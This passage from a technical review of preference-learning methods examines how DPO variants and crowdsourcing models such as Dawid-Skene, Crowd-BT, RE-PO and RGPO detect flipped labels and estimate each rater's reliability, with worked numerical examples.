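A method can produce a better language model without finding the wrong labels. In the same experiment, reliability-weighted DPO and PLC-DPO averaged win rates of 54.1% and 54.0% against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. But the researchers calculated that PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and correct labels, as if it had chosen them at random. For reliability-weighted DPO, between 26% and 51% of the total correction fell on flipped labels, depending on the flip rate.

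Both methods also beat DPO with no flipped labels, winning 52.8% and 53.8% of comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped, both ordered only 61% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for DPO. Some of the improvement in win rates must therefore come from an effect of the weighting other than finding wrong labels, so a higher win rate is poor evidence that a method has found them.

Cho and colleagues report better detection for PLC-DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped label had a higher flip score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. The two results may differ because the later paper recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model after two passes through the data, when the model could have partly memorised the flipped labels. It also measured the correction each label received, which depends on more than the label's flip score.

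### When the model is wrong

All of these methods use the model being trained to find errors in its own training labels. If the model's prediction is wrong, a correct label looks like an error.

Suppose a model trained mostly on old text favours the "Jacob Zuma" answer with a margin of 3, and a careful rater chooses Ramaphosa. The label has a margin of −3, so at ε = 0.2 the marginal-likelihood loss gives it a 17% chance of being correct. Its gradient weight is 0.12, an eighth of its weight under DPO. This loss therefore largely ignores the labels that could correct the model's most confident mistakes. A method that can reverse labels may even reverse this one and train the model on its own mistake.

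Minority opinions cause the same problem. If people's preferences on a pair split 84 to 16 and nobody makes an error, a model that has learned this split gives a minority label a margin of −1.66. With ε set to 0.2, the label's estimated chance of being flipped is 57%, and the loss gives it a weight of 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.84. The majority's labels lose much less weight, so the model's preference for their answer grows, which makes the minority labels look even less likely to be correct. With enough training, the loss treats all the minority labels as errors.

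Correct labels on difficult questions are also at risk of being treated as errors. If a model can't follow a long proof and favours the more fluent answer, it will contradict an expert who noticed the missing step. FA-DPO could make this worse by learning that all labels on long answers are unreliable, when only the non-experts' labels are. PLC-DPO's tie state is meant to help with unclear cases, but Cho and colleagues found that its average weight rose only slightly with human disagreement, from 0.081 on pairs where raters were unanimous to 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most of them called a tie.

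#### Warm-up

The usual precaution is to train the model for a while before using its margins to identify flipped labels. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so early in training the margins should be informative and most flips not yet memorised. FA-DPO uses the model from this stage to fit its flip predictor, then alternates between training the model and the predictor. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, test accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it.

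Warm-up mattered for PLC-DPO too. When Cho and colleagues removed it, along with a rule that limits corrections on uncertain labels, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, which is worse than not correcting the labels at all. However, training with plain DPO for the first 30% of the run barely changed how well the method ranked flipped labels above others.

These experiments mostly used flips unrelated to the model's own errors. If the flips follow a pattern, the model learns it during warm-up. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a case where a minority of flips, concentrated on certain pairs, pulls plain DPO toward the wrong preference. Reweighting that starts from the resulting model changes it little, because the flipped labels now agree with the model and the correct ones contradict it.

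#### A second model

An independent model could check the first model's flags. Cho and colleagues tried this with a separate reward model on pairs with no added flips. In 78% of comparisons, a pair where the reward model disagreed with the label had a higher flip score than a pair where it agreed. The flags therefore don't just reflect the quirks of a single model. But two models can both favour long or confident answers, and a reward model that disagrees with a rater isn't necessarily right. A second model is most useful if it was trained on different raters' labels or on questions with known answers.

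#### A clean subset

Labels that the developer trusts would be a better check, and a small set might be enough. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* compared its translation test with an otherwise identical method that adjusts the weights to improve predictions on clean labels. Win rates with the clean labels were higher by at most 1.5 points on summaries at flip rates of 30% and 40%, and lower by up to 9 points in the other four comparisons. The researchers suggest that their clean set may have been too small to represent the full range of preferences. They judged both methods by the quality of the final models, so the result doesn't show which was better at finding flips.

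A developer can also check the flags directly by collecting trusted labels for a random sample of flagged pairs. A sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, to within about 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to decide whether reversing the flagged labels would do more harm than good. For questions of fact, the new labels should come from people who know the answer. For questions of opinion, it is better to show the pair to the original rater again, because another rater would often side with the majority and seem to confirm that a sincere minority label was wrong.

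## How is each rater's reliability modelled?

A rater's labels on other pairs are evidence of how far to trust their label on a given pair. Methods that assume the same flip rate for every rater can't use that evidence. Estimating a separate reliability for each rater is a circular problem, because a developer needs the true preferences to find out who makes mistakes, but has to infer those preferences from labels without knowing which raters to trust.

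### A table of error rates for each rater

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often individual doctors make errors in patients' records when the patients' true answers are unknown. Their model gives each doctor a table with the probability of each recorded answer for each true answer. For a preference pair, the table has two rows, one for when A is truly better and one for when B is. Each row gives the rater's probabilities of choosing A and B.

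The tables come from EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure":

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, so that raters with fewer errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

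Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs, and each makes errors equally often in both directions. All three agree on 70 pairs. Cal disagrees with the other two on 20 pairs, Ben on 6 and Ana on 4. Measured against the majority vote, Ana is right 96% of the time, Ben 94% and Cal 80%. But if those figures are correct, Ana has a 28% chance of being right when Ben and Cal outvote her. Re-estimating each rater's reliability using such chances, instead of treating the majority as always right, lowers Cal's to 78.2%. Repeating this step until the estimates settle gives 96.5% for Ana, 93.0% for Ben and 77.9% for Cal, and Ana's chance of being right when outvoted rises to 37%.

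The model can also overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, who used it to label the meanings of words in sentences, give an example with two categories. Category 1 is correct for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Two mediocre raters choose category 1 and a better rater chooses category 2. Multiplying each category's frequency by the three raters' chances of giving those labels yields

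- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has an 89% probability of being correct, partly because it is more common. If both categories were equally common, as they are when developers randomise the order of two answers, the better rater's choice would still be more likely to be correct, with a probability of 66%.

A rater who picks the first answer 90% of the time, whichever is better, has two identical rows in their table. Their label multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't affect the result. A rater who always picks the worse answer is as informative as one who always picks the better answer, because the model can reverse their labels. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't distinguish correct labels from reversed ones if too many raters are like this.

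### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item separately, so a rater's label on a pair is informative about the rater only if other people have labelled the same pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank objects such as documents or images from comparisons by crowd workers. Their model, Crowd-BT, combines a reliability for each rater with the Bradley-Terry model. If s_i is the score of item i, rater k prefers it to item j with probability

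η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i).

This is the flip formula with rater k's own flip rate, 1 − η_k. Because each item has a single score, comparisons of some pairs also help predict preferences on others. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A gets a lower reliability estimate, even if nobody else has compared A with C.

Without a correction, Crowd-BT can give infinitely high scores when each item appears in only a few comparisons, for example to an item that won its only comparison. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Chen and colleagues therefore add an imaginary item and an imaginary rater with a reliability of 1. This rater compares the imaginary item with every real one twice, and each side wins once. These added results keep every score finite and give all the items a common opponent.

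Later work builds on the same combination. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses it when every comparison costs money and the buyer must balance cost against ranking quality. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also models each rater's quality, but adds priors on the unknown quantities and derives exact formulas for the EM updates.

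### How much more should a careful rater count?

Suppose a careful rater has a reliability of 0.9 and a careless one has a reliability of 0.6. If one answer is truly better and both are equally likely to be that answer, a label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by η/(1 − η). On the log-odds scale, the label adds

log[η / (1 − η)],

which is 2.20 for the careful rater and 0.41 for the careless one. The careful rater's label therefore deserves more than five times the weight. It would take six careless raters, all independently choosing B, to outweigh one careful rater who chose A. If one careful and one careless rater disagree, the careful one has an 86% chance of being right.

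The marginal-likelihood loss gives the careful rater a similar advantage if it uses each rater's own flip rate. If it uses a pooled rate of 25%, the average of the raters' 10% and 40%, it gives both raters' labels the same gradient weight.

| Label from | Model supports the label (h = 3) | Model is undecided (h = 0) | Model contradicts the label (h = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, flip rate 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
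| Careless rater, flip rate 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Either rater, pooled rate 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

For an undecided model, the two labels have a total weight of 0.50 whether the raters' error rates are pooled or separate. Pooling moves 0.15 of that total from the careful rater to the careless one. If the raters disagree, their labels cancel under the pooled rate, while separate rates leave a net push of 0.30 toward the careful rater's choice.

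Separate rates matter most when the model is confidently wrong. If it favours "Jacob Zuma" with a margin of 3, a careful rater's label for the Ramaphosa answer has a weight of 0.26, about three times its weight under the pooled rate. The same label from the careless rater has almost no effect.

### RE-PO

*RE-PO* applies the Crowd-BT formula to language-model training. It replaces s_i − s_j with the margin h of the model being trained, because answers don't have fixed scores that can be estimated one by one. Every rater starts with the same reliability, 0.9 in the main experiments. Training then alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating the model and the reliabilities.

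The **E-step** calculates w_i, the posterior probability that label i, given by rater k, is correct. The formula is the same as for the marginal-likelihood loss, with the rater's own reliability η_k in place of 1 − ε.

The **M-step** trains the model on each label i as if a share w_i of its copies were correct and the rest reversed. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average of w_i over that rater's labels.

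**Running average.** Recalculating w_i for the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so the practical version uses only the current batch. It moves each rater's reliability part of the way toward the average in that batch:

η_k ← (1 − α) η_k + α × (average w_i of rater k's labels in the batch).

The main experiments use α = 0.1. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 has two labels in a batch, with margins of 3 and −3. The E-step gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.31, which average 0.65. The rater's new reliability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.875.

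DPO margins start at 0, so w_i initially equals η_k. The reliabilities begin to separate only as the model learns preferences from all raters' pooled labels.

The running average also depends mostly on recent labels. If a rater has one label in each batch, their estimated reliability fluctuates about as much as an average of 19 labels, however many they have given in total. In MultiPref, 227 raters gave about 42,000 labels, or 184 each on average, so the running average may discard much of the information about each rater. A smaller α would use more labels, but the estimate would adjust more slowly as the model improves.

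#### The recovery test

*RE-PO* proves that the full version converges to each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. To test this, the researchers treated GPT-4o's choices on pairs from UltraFeedback as the truth and trained a model with half a billion parameters. They simulated raters by copying the dataset and adding a controlled amount of noise to the labels. One setup had a single rater, and the other had two, with the first rater's labels left unchanged while the second's became increasingly noisy. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities in both setups, and the first rater's estimate stayed stable as the second's fell.

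This is good evidence that the procedure works when errors are artificial and each rater labels an entire dataset. Real raters give far fewer labels, and their errors can follow patterns that the model learns.

The estimates for MultiPref's real raters also depend on the starting value. Most were close to 1, but some were much lower. When the researchers raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main group moved closer to 1 and narrowed. Some estimates were still much lower, so the labels contain some evidence about who is less reliable. But the starting value wouldn't matter if the estimates had converged as they do in the proof.

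#### Training without rater identities

Most of the training experiments in *RE-PO* used datasets that don't record who gave each label. The researchers treated all the labels as coming from one virtual rater, whose reliability they described as an average over a pool of different raters. For our careful and careless raters, that average is 0.75, which produces the equal weights in the bottom row of the table.

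With one virtual rater, a label can still lose influence, but only because it disagrees with the model. In one example, the prompt asked only for a category number. The recorded winner gave the right number and continued with a long series of unrelated problems, while the loser gave the same number and a short explanation. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct. That seems reasonable, but the estimate does not use the track record of the person or model that produced the label.

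The researchers also adapted the method to other losses by turning each loss into a probability. They subtract the loss for the recorded label from the loss for the reversed label and apply σ to the difference. For DPO, this gives the expected σ(h). For IPO, the squared terms cancel and leave a multiple of the margin, so by these formulas RE-IPO is the DPO version with a different β. The researchers acknowledge that the converted objective can differ from the original.

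### RGPO

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training the language model. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first applies Dawid and Skene's model to pairs that several people have labelled:

1. Convert every rater's verdict to A, B or a tie.
2. Estimate a three-by-three table of error rates for each rater by EM, without using the text of the prompts or answers.
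3. Choose the most probable verdict for each pair, and discard the pair if that verdict is a tie.
4. Summarise each rater's reliability as the average of the three probabilities of a correct verdict in their table.

The tables can describe habits that a single reliability number can't. For example, a rater who avoids taking sides will have high probabilities in the column for ties.

At this stage, RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% tied under a simple average of the votes. Huang and colleagues report that training became about 19% faster. They credit the cleaner and better-weighted data, but RGPO also left about 19% fewer pairs to train on.

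#### Scaling the loss by consensus

The second stage changes how strongly the language model learns from each remaining pair. Ignoring ties, RGPO gives each rater a share of the vote in proportion to their reliability. It then measures how one-sided the vote is. If answer A has a share P of the vote, the consensus score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The method multiplies the DPO loss by

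½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1],

where λ is 1 by default.

If a careful rater has a reliability of 0.9 and another rater has 0.6, weights proportional to reliability give them 60% and 40% of the vote. Log-odds weights would give the careful rater 84%. With three options, a rater who guesses has a reliability of about one third, so proportional weights give the guesser 27% of the vote against the careful rater. The first stage would correctly give the guesser's label no weight.

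The multiplier doesn't vary much either. At λ = 1, it is 0.88 when all raters agree and 0.50 when the vote is evenly split, so an evenly split pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. If our two raters disagree, P is 0.6 and the multiplier is 0.51. Huang and colleagues also mention normalising the formula's output to a range of 0 to 1, although it already lies within that range. If they stretched it so that an even split gave 0, disputed pairs would have much less influence.

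Most of the discounting therefore happens in the first stage. When the two raters disagree, that stage selects the careful rater's answer because it is more likely to be right. The second stage then weakens training on the pair because of the disagreement, even if everyone who disagreed was careless. Suppose one careful rater chooses A and three careless raters choose B. The first stage selects A, which has a 73% probability of being right, but the proportional shares give B two thirds of the vote. The consensus score depends only on how one-sided the vote is, so support for the rejected answer raises the multiplier.

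#### What the estimates describe

Huang and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.646 among the MultiPref raters, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. The estimates in *RE-PO* for the same group were mostly close to 1, partly because the two numbers measure different things. RGPO assumes one true verdict per pair, so a sincere minority opinion counts as an error, and misjudging ties also lowers a rater's score. In RE-PO, the model can assign a 60% probability to one answer, so a reliable rater can still prefer the other. The starting value of 0.9 may also have kept RE-PO's estimates high.

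Neither figure is simply the share of labels that a rater got wrong. Some of the lowest RGPO estimates, those below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who removed these raters as unreliable would mostly be removing people whose reliability is unknown.

The HelpSteer2 estimates are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. The researchers instead treated each label position in the record as a rater, which gave six "raters" with reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699. They found that scores differed consistently between positions, but acknowledged that using position in place of identity may add noise. Labels in the same position could come from different people on different pairs, so a low estimate for one position isn't a good reason to distrust any particular person.

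### Finding inattentive users

Chat services collect preferences by occasionally showing users two answers to their own question and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted but have no particular reason to answer carefully, and the service can't easily give them test questions or ask them to compare the same answers again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes identifying careless users by generating the two answers with models of different strength.

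They give each user an attentiveness a between 0 and 1. If a fraction p of people would prefer the first answer, the user chooses it with probability

½ + a(p − ½).

This is the flip model again, with attentiveness a = 1 − 2ε. A user with an attentiveness of 0.8 decides properly 80% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, which gives a reliability of 0.9. Our careless rater, with a reliability of 0.6, has an attentiveness of 0.2.

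The same formula, averaged over many questions, predicts how often each user chooses the stronger model. The next table applies it to our two raters, using the stronger model's win rate in each of three pairs that Cai and Li tested.

| Stronger model's win rate with fully attentive users | Careful user chooses it | Careless user chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 88% | 60% |
| 74% | 69% | 55% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 50% | 50% |

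Over 50 comparisons at a win rate of 74%, the careful user would choose the stronger model about 35 times and the careless user about 27 times. Chance typically moves each count by three or four, so the two groups' counts overlap. A wider gap between the models separates the groups better, but it also produces pairs with one very weak answer, which may be less useful for training.

The method uses only the number of times that each user chose each model:

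1. Estimate the win rate under careful judgement. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs.
2. Use EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across users. The researchers try a model with two types of user and one with a continuous range.
3. Combine that distribution with each user's own choices to estimate the user's attentiveness.
4. Remove the users with the lowest estimates, and run ordinary DPO on the remaining labels.

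In the main experiments, the researchers kept the top 80% of users. This method gives equal weight to every user who passes the cutoff and none to the rest. It is easy to implement, but it discards the small amount of information in the careless users' labels and gives full weight to users who only just passed.

The reliability estimate also assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage on every user's questions. A user who asks simple questions that both models answer well may look inattentive because they choose each model about equally often. A user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers may look inattentive too. When the advantage varies, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts.

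The researchers tested the filter on simulated users, in most cases 400 of them, with 50 labels each. A reward model generated the attentive choices, and coin flips generated the rest. These errors had exactly the form the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well it would find careless real users.

### Raters who miss small differences

A constant flip rate is a poor description of a rater who notices large differences between answers but often misses small ones. A rationality parameter fits this rater better. With a separate parameter γ_k for each rater, rater k prefers A with probability

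σ[γ_k (r_A − r_B)].

Many papers write the rater's reliability parameter as β, but γ avoids confusion with the β in DPO. A rater with γ = 0 guesses, and a rater with a high γ almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models of this kind, in which a rater has little influence on the ranking when γ is small and more as γ increases.

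The next table shows how often three raters choose the answer with the higher reward. One follows the plain Bradley-Terry model, one follows it with a 10% flip rate, and one has γ = ½.

| Reward gap | Plain Bradley-Terry | 10% flip rate | γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 98% |

When the rewards of two responses differ by 4, modelling the rater with a flip rate or with a rationality parameter gives almost the same prediction. A developer can tell the two models apart only by looking at both pairs with smaller gaps and pairs with larger ones.

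The choice between a flip rate and γ matters most when a label contradicts a confident reward model. At a margin of −8, the marginal-likelihood loss with a 10% flip rate gives the label a weight of 0.003, because a slip is by far the most likely explanation. The loss for a rater with γ = ½ gives it a weight of 0.49. A rater with that γ would rarely get such an obvious pair wrong, so training treats the label as strong evidence that the reward gap is smaller than the reward model estimated.

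A misclick can also distort the estimate of γ. A wrong choice at a reward gap of 8 is 54 times as likely from a rater with γ = ½ as from one with γ = 1. Cancelling that evidence would take 22 correct choices in a row at a gap of 2. A skilled rater who occasionally hits the wrong button could therefore lose influence on every pair, including the close ones where their skill is most useful.

Different errors call for different models:

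| What the rater does | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random on a fixed share of pairs | One reliability per rater, as in Crowd-BT, RE-PO or the attentiveness model |
| Favours the first answer, or calls too many pairs ties | A table of error rates, as in RGPO |
| Notices large differences but misses small ones | A rationality parameter |
| Judges one subject well and another badly | A separate estimate for each subject |

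Real raters probably make several of these errors. The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed possible signs of both difficulty with close choices and mistakes on clear ones. A developer could give each rater both a flip rate and a rationality parameter, but would need enough of that rater's labels on both clear and close pairs to estimate the two separately.

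## When can a rater's reliability be recovered from the data?

A developer can measure a rater's reliability only by comparing the rater's labels with a reference, such as other raters' labels, a model's predictions or answers the developer already knows. How often the labels match the reference depends on both the rater's reliability and the reference's quality, so the developer has to separate the two to score the rater.

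### Three raters on the same pairs

Suppose that every pair has one truly better answer, and that raters make errors independently and equally often in both directions. The algebra is simplest in terms of attentiveness, a = 2η − 1, which is 1 for a rater who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

η₁η₂ + (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) = ½ + ½a₁a₂.

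Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product a₁a₂, which we can call c₁₂. With a third rater there are three such products, and

c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = a₁².

Take three raters, Dana, Eli and Fay, who agree at these rates:

| Raters | Agreement | Product of attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | 74% | 0.48 |
| Dana and Fay | 58% | 0.16 |
| Eli and Fay | 56% | 0.12 |

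Dana's attentiveness is √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so her reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.8 for Eli and 0.6 for Fay. The developer doesn't need to know which answer was better on any pair.

The square root can be positive or negative, which leaves two solutions. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, because reversing every label doesn't change which raters agree. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that the solution is unique if at least three raters are not guessing at random and the raters' attentiveness adds up to more than zero. The second condition is safe to assume if raters are merely careless, but it can fail if their tastes differ. For example, if two raters always choose the longer answer and two always choose the shorter one, the sum is zero, and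 you can't tell from the agreement rates which pair is right.

Full tables of error rates, like Dawid and Skene's, contain more unknowns. Estimating how often each combination of all the raters' labels occurs would require far too much data, since ten raters with three options each can produce 59,049 combinations. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the label combinations from three raters at a time are enough to determine the tables.

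#### Why two raters are not enough

If only Dana and Eli label the pairs, the developer learns only the product of their attentiveness values, 0.48. Their reliabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.85 each, or 1 and 0.74. The developer should give Dana somewhat more influence in the first case, treat them equally in the second, and ignore Eli whenever they disagree in the third.

A third rater who guesses doesn't help, because that rater agrees with each of the others half the time, however careful they are. The formula for Dana's reliability then becomes zero divided by zero.

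Adding raters doesn't make their reliability recoverable if every shared pair has one label from a staff member and one from a freelancer. Doubling every staff member's attentiveness and halving every freelancer's would leave the product of the two raters' values unchanged on every shared pair, as long as no value exceeded 1. The developer needs some pairs labeled by two staff members or two freelancers, or an independent measure of one person's reliability.

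#### How many shared pairs it takes

Fay is only slightly better than a guesser, so chance variation can change the estimates a lot. On 100 pairs, she and Eli should agree about 56 times, but that number typically varies by five. If they agree 61 times and the other agreement rates are exactly as expected, Dana's estimated reliability falls from 90% to 80%. If they agree 53 times, it rises to 107%, which is impossible.

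Bonald and Combes prove that, for any method, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows rapidly as the most informative raters become less attentive. By their rule, replacing Fay with a second rater as good as Eli would cut the number about ninefold. Sparse overlap also increases the number of pairs needed. If each rater labels a random tenth of the pairs, the total has to be 100 times as large, so each rater has to give ten times as many labels.

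Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use the same three-rater formula to calculate confidence intervals. They tested the intervals on random trios of raters from three crowdsourcing datasets. In one, 19 people judged whether each of 48 pairs of sports photos showed the same athlete. The intervals contained the raters' actual error rates at least as often as their confidence levels required, even though everyone did worse on hard tasks, so the errors weren't independent. In a dataset of students grading one another's work, the intervals were slightly too narrow at confidence levels below 70%. These results support using the intervals to warn of uncertainty, although a correct interval from 48 tasks can be too wide to act on.

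#### When preferences are really divided

The formula also assumes that each pair has one right answer. Suppose people's true preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair, and an attentive rater's verdict is a random draw from that split. Every product is then multiplied by (2 × 0.84 − 1)² = 0.46, and every estimated attentiveness by its square root, 0.68. Dana, Eli and Fay appear to have reliabilities of 77%, 70% and 57% instead of 90%, 80% and 60%.

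The estimates still rank the raters correctly, but they are too low. A developer could use them to decide which raters to trust more, but not as flip rates.

### Which datasets have the necessary overlap?

These calculations require several labels per pair and a record of which rater gave each label. Many preference datasets lack one or both.

| Dataset | Identifies raters? | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
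| MultiPref | Yes, 227 people | Four |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Three to five |
| PRISM | Yes | Usually one person's scores |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | The researchers could tell raters apart | Usually one, plus a shared pool |
| UltraFeedback data used in *RE-PO* | No | One |

In HelpSteer2, multiple raters labeled the same items, but the dataset doesn't identify them, so we can estimate an average agreement rate but not any individual's reliability. PRISM identifies its raters, so we can measure how consistent each person is. But people mostly scored answers to their own prompts, so few items have labels from more than one rater.

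Any two raters in MultiPref share very few response pairs, even though each pair has four labels. The roughly 10,500 pairs give about 63,000 cases in which two people labelled the same pair. These cases are spread over 25,651 possible combinations of two raters, so with random assignment each combination would share only about 2.5 pairs on average. An agreement rate based on two or three pairs is too imprecise to use in a calculation with a single trio of raters.

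Combining many comparisons solves this problem. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends the three-rater method to raters who share only some tasks, by scoring each rater in several trios and calculating the uncertainty of each result. The EM method that Huang and colleagues use combines all the overlaps at once. An average MultiPref rater has 184 labels and can be compared with three other raters on each, which gives about 550 comparisons, although the three comparisons on any one pair aren't independent.

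### Pairs with only one label

When each pair has only one label, raters can't be compared on the same pair. If the developer also allows every pair its own unrelated preference probability, the labels contain no information about reliability. The best fit then treats every recorded winner as certain to win and every rater as perfect. A language model that memorises its training pairs approaches this fit, because the margins of all the labels grow and the estimated chance that each label is correct rises toward 1.

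To learn anything about the raters, the developer needs a prediction that doesn't come from the label itself.

#### A model that has learned from other pairs

A model trained on many raters' labels can predict what people would prefer on a new pair. If those predictions are right, they can take the place of the missing second and third raters. *RE-PO* proves a theorem about this case. It assumes that

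- the model's probabilities equal the true preferences,
- at least some of the rater's pairs aren't evenly split, and
- the update uses the average over unlimited labels from that rater.

Under these conditions, repeating the reliability update leads to the rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof looks at how well each possible reliability η explains the rater's labels. If p is the model's probability for the recorded winner, the average log-likelihood is

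L(η) = average of log[ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)].

This curve bends downward everywhere, so it has a single peak. Its slope is the updated reliability minus the current one, divided by η(1 − η), so EM stops changing the estimate only at the peak. At the true reliability, the average probability that a label is correct equals that reliability, so the peak is at the true reliability. Each round of EM raises the likelihood until the estimate reaches the peak.

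The first assumption does most of the work. Consider a rater who chooses answer A on 74% of a large set of pairs where 90% of people truly prefer A. The reliability that best explains these labels depends on what the model believes:

| Model's probability that A is preferred | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.90 (correct) | 80% |
| 0.99 | 74% |
| 0.10 | 20% |

A rater's estimated reliability is too high when the model is underconfident and too low when it is overconfident. If the model prefers the wrong answer, a good rater looks less accurate than someone guessing at random. *RE-PO* acknowledges this last risk, and its experiments start from language models that already have reasonable preferences.

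In actual training, the model learns its probabilities from the same labels it uses to estimate the raters' reliability. Every row of the table fits a 74% share for A equally well. If most raters resemble this one, the labels can't be used to distinguish a true preference of 0.90 with rater errors from one of 0.74 without errors. The starting value then influences the result of training, which is consistent with how the MultiPref estimates moved when the researchers changed it.

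Differences between raters are easier to recover. If a second rater chooses A on 58% of similar pairs, the first rater is three times as attentive as the second in every row. This comparison fails when the raters judge different kinds of pairs. A specialist who works only on questions that the model gets wrong will look unreliable compared with someone who works on easy ones.

#### A known difference between the answers' sources

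Cai and Li compare each user's choices with the expected advantage of a stronger model over a weaker one. They also give a simple example of how this comparison can fail to reveal the user's attentiveness. Suppose a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, and the stronger model may win 60% of careful comparisons, since ½ + 1 × (0.6 − ½) = 0.6. Or the stronger model may win every careful comparison, and the user's attentiveness may be 0.2, since ½ + 0.2 × (1 − ½) = 0.6. Both cases predict the same 60% rate, so more labels from this user can't distinguish them.

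Outside information about the win rate solves the problem. If the developer knows that the stronger model wins no more than 70% of careful comparisons, Cai and Li's algorithm can rule out the second explanation.

The suggested few dozen expert labels would give only a rough estimate of the win rate. With 50 labels and a true win rate of 74%, the estimate is typically off by about six points. At that true win rate, a user with an attentiveness of 0.8 chooses the stronger model 69% of the time. The developer would estimate this user's attentiveness at 0.64 if they believed the win rate was 80%, and at more than 1 if they believed it was 68%.

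The ranking of users is less sensitive to the assumed win rate. When two users have the same number of labels and face the same true win rate, the one who chooses the stronger model more often gets the higher attentiveness estimate, whatever win rate is assumed. Removing the lowest 20% of users is therefore much less sensitive to a poor estimate of the win rate than removing everyone below a fixed level of attentiveness.

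### Flips or a flat reward scale?

A developer also has to decide whether a rater's errors are random slips or come from weak sensitivity to differences in quality, and can't tell which from pairs of responses that are close in quality.

For a small reward gap d, the Bradley-Terry probability is approximately ½ + d/4. A flip rate of ε changes this to ½ + (1 − 2ε)d/4. Multiplying the reward gap by a rationality parameter γ changes it to ½ + γd/4. These approximations are identical when γ = 1 − 2ε, so on close pairs a flip rate of 10% looks like a reward gap multiplied by 0.8.

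| Reward gap | Chooses the better answer, 10% flip rate | Chooses the better answer, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 68% | 69% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 89% | 96% |
| 8 | 90% | 99.8% |

At a gap of 1, the two predictions differ by half a percentage point, and telling them apart would take roughly 33,000 labels. At a gap of 4, about 70 labels would be enough, because the flips cap accuracy at 1 − ε, or 90%.

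The developer must already know that the gap between the two answers is large, though. If a tenth of people sincerely prefer the weaker answer, even careful raters will choose the stronger one no more than 90% of the time. The safest evidence comes from pairs where one answer contains a plain error that nobody would prefer.

Flips can also reveal themselves by making comparisons of the same answers inconsistent. In the earlier example with a 20% flip rate, A beat C only 79% of the time, although the other two comparisons implied 89%. A flat reward scale would still give 89%, because the reward gaps would add up. A developer who observed 79% could therefore infer that labels had flipped, provided that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the raters judge all three pairs by the same standard. Language-model datasets seldom compare the same answers often enough to measure such a difference.

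### Test questions and sampling error

A developer can estimate a rater's reliability most directly by asking questions whose answers the developer already knows. The share of correct choices estimates the rater's reliability without requiring overlapping labels or a trained model.

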